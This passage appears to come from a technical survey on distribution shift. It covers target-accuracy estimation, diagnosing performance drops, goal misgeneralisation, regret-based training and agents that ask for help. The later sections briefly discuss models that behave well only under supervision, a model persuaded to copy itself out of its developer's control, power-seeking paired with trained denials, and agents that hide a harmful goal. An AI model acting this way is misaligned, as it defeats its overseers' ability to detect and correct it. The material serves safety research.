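In the scanner example, the target labels were assumed to be right on average. In practice, a hospital's first labels may all come from one week, or from patients whose masses looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. Suppose such labels are off by 0.3 on average, in the same direction as the source estimate. With 100 labels and a weight of 0.8, the blend has an expected squared error of about 0.085, twice that of the source estimate alone. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct the bias, and the formula would give them even more weight. Labels from a smaller, random sample of patients would be better.

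Fine-tuning on a narrow sample can also erase knowledge that the model will need later. Lee, Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple network when the target sample contains only some of the inputs that matter. Tuning every layer fits the new examples but changes the model's predictions for inputs the sample lacks, while tuning only the first layer avoids this. In their experiment without labels, a model kept adapting to a stream of corrupted photographs, and its accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when all layers could change but rose to 49.0% when only the first group could.

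Specialisation also increases error if the builders are wrong about where the model will be used. Suppose the source estimate is exactly right for the old scanner, and the 100 labels from the new scanner are representative. Moving from the source estimate to the best blend reduces the squared error at the new scanner from 0.04 to 0.008, but raises it at the old one from 0 to 0.032. The gain and the loss are both 0.032, so builders choosing between these two estimates should use the blend only if the model is more likely to be used on the new scanner than on the old one.

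The builders can reduce the expected error by specialising less to the new scanner. If the new scanner has probability $p$, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is $p$ times the earlier weight. With 100 labels and $p=0.5$, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the expected squared error is 0.012, compared with 0.020 for either the source estimate or the blend with weight 0.8. If the builders can identify the scanner when the model is used, they can keep both versions instead of compromising.

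## Estimating performance in the target before deployment

However builders trained a model, they need to know how often it will be wrong at the new site. A hospital that would accept an error rate of 10% but not 20% can't use a model whose error rate could be either. How well builders can estimate this rate depends on whether they have labelled target examples, unlabelled target inputs or neither.

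### With labelled target examples

A random sample of labelled target examples gives an estimate without any assumption about how the target differs from the training data. If a model is right on 80 of 100 such examples, the 95% interval for its accuracy is

$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.80\pm0.078,$$

or about 8 points either way. Halving the width takes four times as many labels, and an interval of 1 point either way takes about 6,100.

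The estimate is much less precise for rare cases. If only 10 of the 100 masses are malignant and the model detects 8 of them, the interval for its detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

Builders also need separate labels for choosing a model and for measuring it. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently, the best score among them on the same 100 examples will average about 87%. If test-time adaptation will keep changing the model during use, builders have to measure the adapted version, on inputs in the order they will arrive.

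### When a program can check the answers

For some tasks a program can do the marking. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training rewards the correct ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a guarantee for such a model on a new distribution of prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

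$$\mathrm{acc}_Q\ \ge\ \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_Q-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_Q$ is the measured accuracy on $m$ random target prompts with $n$ answers to each. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers per prompt, we can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at most 2.4 percentage points below the measured one. Unlimited answers per prompt would reduce this margin only to 2.1 points, because the number of prompts is the main limit.

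The guarantee for new prompts from the training distribution is looser, at 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy, even though each of the four training sets had more than 400,000 prompts. Training used those prompts to choose the model, so the guarantee includes a penalty for the model's complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to store the changes that training made. The guarantee for the target has no such penalty, provided the builders fix the model before they use the target prompts.

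Zhu, Alur and Kang trained separate versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or database queries, and tested each version on the other three subjects. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. The largest gain was 25.9 points, on general knowledge after training on mathematics, and the worst result was a loss of 4.0 points on mathematics after training on database queries.

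The checker still depends on human work. In these experiments it compared each answer with a reference answer or ran unit tests, so the builders didn't have to mark 262,144 answers by hand, but somebody had to prepare 4,096 prompts and supply a reference answer or unit tests for each. The guarantee also covers only what the program checks, so code with a bug that the unit tests miss still counts as correct.

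### Agreement between models

Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target inputs requires a further assumption, as the earlier example of two hospitals with the same images and opposite labels showed.

One assumption comes from a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*, after the title of a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. In many collections of models for the same task, accuracy in the target is related to accuracy on the training distribution by

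$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ are the same for all the models but differ between targets, so finding them would normally take target labels. *Agreement on the line*, which Baek and colleagues described in 2022, is the further observation that the rates at which pairs of models agree often follow the same line. Builders can then estimate accuracy in four steps:

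1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled data from the training distribution, and how often each pair of models agrees there.
2. Count how often each pair agrees on the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Fit a line to the transformed agreement rates.
4. Use that line to convert each model's training-distribution accuracy into a predicted target accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 85% of training-distribution inputs and 70% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 92% and 82% (invented numbers). After a probit transform of these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of 1.06 and an intercept of −0.57. For a model with 90% accuracy on the training distribution, the line predicts about 78% accuracy in the target.

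The prediction fails if models agree on wrong answers. Two classifiers that both label the coloured digits by colour agree on every image in every environment, so their agreement stays the same when their accuracy collapses in the test environment. The accuracy line also fails on these data. Ordinary training had higher accuracy than invariant risk minimisation in the training environments but much lower accuracy in the test environment, so a line through the two results slopes downwards.

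The agreement method also did badly in a medical comparison. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) used several methods to rank 44 chest X-ray models and compared the results with the models' true rankings by AUROC on four outside datasets. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.32 for the agreement method. Simply ranking the models by AUROC on the training distribution gave 0.73. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they measure only ranking quality, not the accuracy of the performance estimates.

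### Effective robustness

Some models do much better in the target than the accuracy line predicts. A model's *effective robustness* is the difference:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P(f))+b\big),$$

where builders fit $a$ and $b$ to a reference group of ordinary models. It separates models that cope better with the shift from models that are simply more accurate everywhere.

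*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports the share of ImageNet accuracy that various classifiers kept under natural shifts, such as sketches or bad weather. The table's last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Model | Trained on image–text pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept | Accuracy under natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
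| AlexNet | No | 56.5% | 32% | 18% |
| CLIP, small | Yes | 59.8% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-34 | No | 73.3% | 42% | 31% |
| CLIP, large | Yes | 75.5% | 94% | 71% |
| ResNet-152 (SimCLR) | No | 81.0% | 58% | 47% |
| FixResNeXt-101 | No | 86.4% | 79% | 69% |

Interpolating between ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 suggests that an ordinary model with the large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy would score about 35% under natural shifts. The large CLIP model scores 71%, so its effective robustness is roughly 35 points. Effective robustness differs from the share of ImageNet accuracy a model keeps under shift. FixResNeXt-101 keeps a larger share than the small CLIP model, but ordinary models generally keep more as their ImageNet accuracy rises. Under the same shifts, the small CLIP model scores about 20 points above ordinary models of similar ImageNet accuracy.

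These models are from 2022 or earlier. ResNet-34 was trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs that may have included many sketches and unusual photographs, so CLIP's advantage may come partly from having seen similar inputs before. Builders who fit a line to one family of models may find it far off for another.

### With no target data

STAMP, the method that Mahbub and Biswas propose, uses only data from the training distribution. It compares a model's outputs on two kinds of image pair. Images in a related pair show the same patient at different visits, or two objects of the same class. Images in a random pair come from different patients or classes. The score is

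$$\mathrm{STAMP}(f)=1-\frac{\text{mean squared distance between outputs for related pairs}}{\text{mean squared distance between outputs for random pairs}}.$$

One of the X-ray models, a ResNet-18, had mean squared distances of 0.0050 for related pairs and 0.0224 for random pairs, which gives a score of 0.78. A model that reacts to posture or scanner settings should give different outputs for two X-rays of the same patient, and so score lower.

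The theory assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same, that the inputs change by a bounded amount, and that small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the output. It also assumes that target error rises with the spread of outputs within a class and falls with the distance between classes. Mahbub and Biswas then derive an approximate limit on the target error,

$$4\times\frac{1-\mathrm{STAMP}}{\mathrm{STAMP}}+\text{a term for the size of the shift}.$$

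At a score of 0.8 the first term is already 100%, and the best X-ray model scored only 0.805. The formula therefore gives no useful information about how often any of these models will be wrong. STAMP can help builders choose between models, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether the best one is good enough.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true AUROC for the 44 X-ray models.

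| Outside dataset | STAMP | AUROC on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

Builders who have labelled data from the training distribution could thus rank the models about as well by testing them on that data. STAMP does seem to add some information, since its correlation with performance on VinDr-CXR was still 0.545 after adjusting for AUROC on the training distribution. The correlations were higher for 27 ImageNet models, at 0.905 to 0.984 on five kinds of shift, and 0.662 to 0.949 after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy.

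The method can also overrate a model that is stable only on the training data. One network's rank by STAMP differed by 21 places from its rank by performance on VinDr-CXR, apparently because its outputs varied unusually little between X-rays of the same patient, and this stability did not carry over to the new hospital. STAMP also cannot detect a shortcut that never varies in training. The good and bad models in the red pixel example have the same STAMP score, and they would also score the same on any other measure that uses only their outputs on the training photos.

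### Finding the cause of a drop

If the builders test the model on labelled target data and find that it does worse there, they can use the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) to split the drop into parts that call for different remedies.

Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the training relation, and $r_Q(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the target relation. Builders can compare the two only at inputs that occur in both places. The method therefore defines a shared distribution $S$, with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in training and target. The change in risk is then

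$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

The first term is large if inputs that were hard in training are more common in the target. The second measures the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

To estimate the terms, builders train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, they weight each example by its predicted probability of coming from the other sample. Unlike density ratios, which can be very large, these weights never exceed 1.

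Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, using models to predict whether a person has a job. In one case they trained a model without information about education, and its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, to 61% in Maryland. In the other two cases the target was the general population, but the training data contained only people aged 25 or under in one and too many of them in the other. The table gives the three terms in percentage points, and the target accuracy before and after a remedy.

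| Training data | Harder mix of inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education data | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| Only ages up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data from all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many aged up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

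If the first term is large, builders have reason to reweight the data they already have, and if the third is large, they have reason to collect examples of the unfamiliar kind. If the second is large, they can collect target labels and retrain, or look for a missing input. In the West Virginia case the missing input was education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Once the model included education, it needed no training data from Maryland.

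The last row does not fit these rules neatly, because reweighting worked well even though the third term was the largest. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The division between changed inputs and a changed relation is more informative.

They also used the method to explain why DANN, which aligns features between training and target, did no better than ordinary training on satellite images. They applied the decomposition to the features each network had learned. With ordinary training, changes in the features accounted for about 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and changes in the relation between features and label accounted for almost none. DANN reduced the first figure to 1.7 points, but the second rose to 5.3. Alignment had removed most of the difference in features, but it made the same features relate to the label differently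 in training and target.

The diagnosis requires enough labelled target data to measure differences of a few points. In the West Virginia case, the standard error of the second term was about one point. A hospital with 100 labels could not identify the cause of a 9-point drop, because its estimate of target accuracy alone would be uncertain by about 8 points. The method also compares only two distributions at a time, and it cannot show whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed where their inputs do not overlap.

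### Whether past shifts resemble the next one

Builders who have deployed a model before often forecast performance from past deployments. If accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points at each of the last four hospitals, they expect a similar fall at the fifth. This assumes that results in past environments predict results in a new one, as does DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule for choosing hyperparameters. Builders can test the assumption by forecasting the result in each past environment from the results in the others.

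The chest X-ray results show how such a forecast can fail. On the first three outside datasets, AUROC on the training distribution had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with true performance. A forecast based on those three would have predicted a similar correlation on RSNA, but it was 0.29. RSNA tests for pneumonia alone, while the training figure is an average over 14 findings, so RSNA differed in a way that the first three had not.

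Among the image classifiers that Feuer and colleagues tested, the large CLIP model and EfficientNet-L2 both have about 71% accuracy under natural shifts, by the same multiplication as before. Under artificial shifts, such as added noise and blur, EfficientNet-L2 has 72% and CLIP has 51%. Builders who tested only on natural shifts would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Even if the premise is correct, a few past environments support only a weak forecast. By the $1/(m+1)$ rule given earlier, there is a one in five chance that the drop at a fifth hospital will be larger than at any of the previous four. If conditions change over time, builders should also forecast later sites from earlier ones, because leaving out sites at random lets the forecast use data from after the period it is predicting.

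A small labelled sample from the target can show that a forecast was bad. Suppose the builders predicted 78% accuracy and the model is right on 60 of 100 random target examples. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 70%, so the forecast was wrong. If the model is right on 75, the interval is about 67% to 83%, which is consistent with the forecast but also with a true accuracy of 70%.

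## General-purpose models and agents

The company in the earlier examples did not know which hospital would buy its classifier, but it knew that the buyer would use it on mammograms. The builders of a general-purpose model know much less about how it will be used. People use the same language model to write code, check contracts and plan holidays, and they also use it as an *agent*, which takes a series of actions, for example on websites. No target distribution known in advance describes all these uses.

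### A target that depends on the model

The target is a mixture of uses that changes as people find new ones, and it also depends on the model. Suppose an assistant has an error rate of 2% on translations, which make up 90% of requests, and 20% on legal questions, which make up the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. The builders then halve the error rate on legal questions, more lawyers start using the assistant, and legal questions rise to half of all requests. The overall error rate is now 6%, even though the new model is at least as good on both kinds of request. If $Q_f$ is the distribution of requests that model $f$ receives after release, the builders care about $R_{Q_f}(f)$, but they cannot sample from $Q_f$ before they release $f$.

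An agent can also change its surroundings directly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns continuously in a small simulated world, where it gets rewards for chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, there were usually about ten trees, so chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it drove them extinct.

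Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that reinforcement learning for agents needs simulated environments with reward signals, which are expensive to build. Developers therefore tend to train agents on a narrow set of tasks and deploy them on a much broader, changing set.

### Target-like images in web-scale training data

Some researchers hope that a model pretrained on enough varied data will also cope with unfamiliar inputs. CLIP's high effective robustness to sketches seemed to support this, but its training data may have included many sketches.

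*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by separating natural images from *renditions*, such as paintings, sketches and clip art. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 11 million other renditions remained in the data.

They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates to leave about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of the images assigned to each type were assigned correctly. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with the ambiguous images left out. They also removed images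 of the wrong type from the test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

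On most rendition test sets, models trained without renditions were only about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on a random sample. The ratio was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from training images that resembled the target domain.

The model still learned something about renditions from the natural images. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, although renditions that the classifier missed may have contributed to it. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

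Pretrained models can also fail on images similar to those in their training data. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on several environments and tested on another. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data only weakly predicted accuracy. How closely the pretrained model matched the image to the name of its class before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to 100% for the best-matched images and close to zero for some of the worst-matched ones, on which every fine-tuning method did poorly. Some badly matched images may have wrong labels, but the pattern suggests that fine-tuning added little that transfers to new environments.

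A similar problem can occur when developers join two pretrained models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes connecting a vision model to a language model with an adapter trained on pairs of images and text. Even if both models have learned about zebras separately, the combined model fails to recognise them if the training pairs include none. This happened with the concepts held out of the training pairs in every setup, including one with 7 billion parameters.

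There is also evidence that large vision models can handle new kinds of input. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that should be very rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are themselves photographs. They had 58 models and 19 people sort the distorted images into 16 classes, and the best models matched or beat the best people. This is better evidence of generalisation than a test on sketches, but the test covers only distortions that leave the correct label unchanged.

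### The case for covering many environments

For a user, it does not matter whether a model handles sketches because it generalises well or because it was trained on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that some tests overstate generalisation, but also that adding the missing environment to the training data improves performance in that environment. Builders who know the target can select data for it. If they expect many targets, they can reasonably try to cover as many environments as possible, and the coverage results at the start explain why this can work.

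Training on many environments can also help a model handle one that is missing from its training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles and tested them on sketches of certain classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.5% |
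| Natural images and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other classes from the test's class list | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles to the training data closed about two fifths of the performance gap between training on natural images and training on sketches of the tested classes. This did not help for every style, and all the models trained without target examples failed on very simple line drawings.

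Adding sketches of only some classes on the list slightly lowered accuracy on the other listed classes, possibly because the model learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Sketches of classes outside the list did not cause this problem, because those classes were not possible answers in the test.

### Language models trained on some tasks and tested on others

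Similar experiments with language models have had mixed results. Researchers often train a model on mathematics and then test it on other subjects.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved results on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), however, reinforcement learning on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, programming and science, but results in logic, simulation and questions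 about tables improved mainly when the training included those subjects.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming, but not at every task. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will improve on other tasks when it improves on its training tasks, or that a result for one model will hold for another.

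Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which a model selects a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems support most and rescales their probabilities. Suppose a model would use strategies A, B and C on a new task with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% (invented numbers), and the training problems support A and B equally but not C. After training, the probabilities are 62.5%, 37.5% and zero. If only B works on the new task, and the model always carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, its success rate falls from 20% to zero.

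The model's answers partly fit this theory. On 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may also be able to use those strategies, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time.

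The similarity between an agent's training environment and its target environment may matter less than one would expect. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. In early experiments, its scores in unseen environments fell as its scores in the training environment rose. The table shows how well each training environment preserved performance in the others.

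| Training environment | Information to process | Planning difficulty | Performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | Medium | High | High |

Training on Sokoban prepared the agent for SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's tasks are much more like SciWorld's. Four environments are too few to separate the effects of information and planning. There is stronger evidence for the effect of information: adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations, without changing the task, consistently improved performance in other environments. Reasoning step by step during training also helped preserve performance in unseen environments. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning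 protected performance in the environments it covered but worsened it in those it left out.

These experiments used fairly small models, so the size of the effects may be different in the largest ones.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation*, a worse failure than a loss of skill, occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

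The main example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner skilfully around obstacles and kept losing reward, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

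When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing useful. This loss of capability was much less harmful than following the bad guide.

Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, without assuming that the agent has internal desires. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation also requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, which they test by asking whether it would do so after a little further training.

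The training reward was correct, but visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner earned the same reward. This is the red pixel problem with goals in place of labels. The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example arithmetic dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6.

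They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples do not show how common it is.

### Training on situations with high regret

One remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and the unintended one require different actions. Developers may not know which situations those are, but the minimax regret rule can help find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse is meant to reach the cheese, but the cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner works nearly as well.

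Each maze is a *level*, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal gets a much lower return (total reward) under the intended goal than the best possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share in deployment. All returns are between 0 and 1, and $C$ is the loss of return that counts as large.

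Ordinary training maximises average return. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may produce a policy that is optimal for the unintended goal and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment. This can happen because a policy that always goes to the corner loses return only in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1\%$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, training could stop at this policy. If every deployment level is distinguishing and $C=0.5$, the policy loses more than half of the maximum return in deployment.

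The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Because the policy can observe the whole level, one policy could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the minimum is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

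for every distribution $\Lambda$ over the allowed levels, where $V$ is the average return for the intended goal. The theorem does not cover situations outside the set of levels, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the rare ones.

In practice, an algorithm searches for levels with high regret during training:

1. Generate new levels and estimate the agent's regret in each.
2. Keep those with the highest estimates in a store.
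3. Train the agent on levels from the store, update the estimates and repeat.

This increases the share of training spent on rare distinguishing levels. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and the store holds 100 levels. Of the first 100,000 levels the algorithm generates, about 100 will be distinguishing. If the agent still goes to the corner and the regret estimates are accurate, these levels could fill the store, and their share of training would rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

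This approach was compared with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels in three kinds of maze. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralisation in two of them and about 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which also edited stored levels to create similar ones and calculated regret exactly, succeeded in all three mazes at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%.

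The methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the search to find enough of them. When there were none, the methods worked only if the edits could create them. A builder who never thinks of moving the cheese would therefore have to rely on the edits to move it.

Errors in estimated regret caused another failure. Exact regret is rarely available, so the practical version estimates it by subtracting the agent's current return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. In the third maze, the agent collects keys to open chests, and the distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests. If an agent opens one chest in a level where it could open three, and it has never opened more than one there, its estimated regret is zero but its true regret is two chests. With these estimates, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

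The search can also stall when some regret is unavoidable, for instance because the agent cannot see part of the maze. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that training then concentrates on levels where no further improvement is possible. If one level has an unavoidable regret of 0.5, training may never select another level with a regret of 0.3 that it could eliminate. The paper's refinement continues to improve the agent in the other levels without raising its worst-case regret.

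### Training and testing on data that mimic deployment

Developers who have already released a model can use its logs to see what people ask for, instead of guessing which situations will arise. But those requests come from an earlier model's users and reflect what they used it for. Liu and colleagues note that logs usually contain one attempt per request, made by an older version of the model, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts by the current version. Replaying a logged conversation has a similar limitation, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model.

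*Online training* keeps updating the model on new cases as they arrive, so the training distribution follows the target. *Learning Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research agenda on alignment, notes that online training bounds only average regret, so single errors could still occur. If an agent makes a harmful error in one action out of 10,000 on average, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such error over 10,000 actions. That risk may be acceptable for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but not for an agent that could cause a disaster with one action. AISI asks whether similar techniques could check proposed actions before the agent carries them out.

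Another proposal on the agenda is to search for inputs that would make a model behave maliciously and add them to the training data. These inputs could resemble deployment more closely than ordinary test cases do. This matters most if a model behaves well only under supervision, because the move from supervised testing to unsupervised use is then a distribution shift, and records of supervised behaviour would not reveal the problem.

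### Training on a broader range of situations

The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) argues that builders should train on situations well beyond those they expect in the next deployment. Otherwise they would be relying on good behaviour in small everyday tasks to carry over to decisions with much higher stakes. The post recommends varying both the type of decision and its context. For example, builders could generate many versions of a scenario in which a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, varying the details and length.

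The post compares this to recognising forks. A model trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but may fail on one with six, and is even more likely to fail on a wooden fork with two tines seen from below. Builders can fill these gaps in the training data only if they think of them.

Adding a small proportion of unusual scenarios might have little downside. But it could backfire if these scenarios conflict with the rest of the training, for example if builders train a model to seek power in most tasks and then train it to say that it never would. The post reports no experiments, and its author is unsure how much the approach would help. The results with sketches support broad coverage in general, but they also show that badly chosen additions can make a model slightly worse.

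### Agents that ask for help

Broader training cannot cover every situation. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Its training does not show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that agents recognise such situations, ask a person for help, and avoid risky actions until help arrives. One person could then supervise many agents, because each would need attention only occasionally.

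An agent that knew its probability of error could decide when to ask for help by weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a request for help, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. That chance is hard to estimate in an unfamiliar situation.

Plaut and colleagues tested several methods for deciding when an agent should ask for help in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Asking for help meant handing over control to an expert for the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best: asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and asking at random moments during play. More sophisticated methods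 for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests that moving a small coin is too subtle a change for methods designed to detect more obvious differences.

Asking at random moments worked because an agent that fails to find the coin keeps playing longer and so has more chances to ask. This depends on the pursuit of the wrong goal being harmless. If the agent did serious damage as soon as it reached the wall, help would often come too late.

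Shah and colleagues describe a different approach, in which builders keep several models that all fit the training data and the agent asks a person when the models disagree. In CoinRun, one model might head for the coin and another for the wall. As with the candidate set, requiring all the models to agree can make the agent too cautious.

When an agent asks for help, the answers also provide labels from the deployment environment, but only for cases where the agent was unsure. By contrast, AISI notes that when a model simply declines difficult requests, its developers don't see how it would have handled them and so have less to train on. A model with a harmful goal could also avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this and intends the method as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its goal, rather than as a way to catch an agent that is already hiding its goal.
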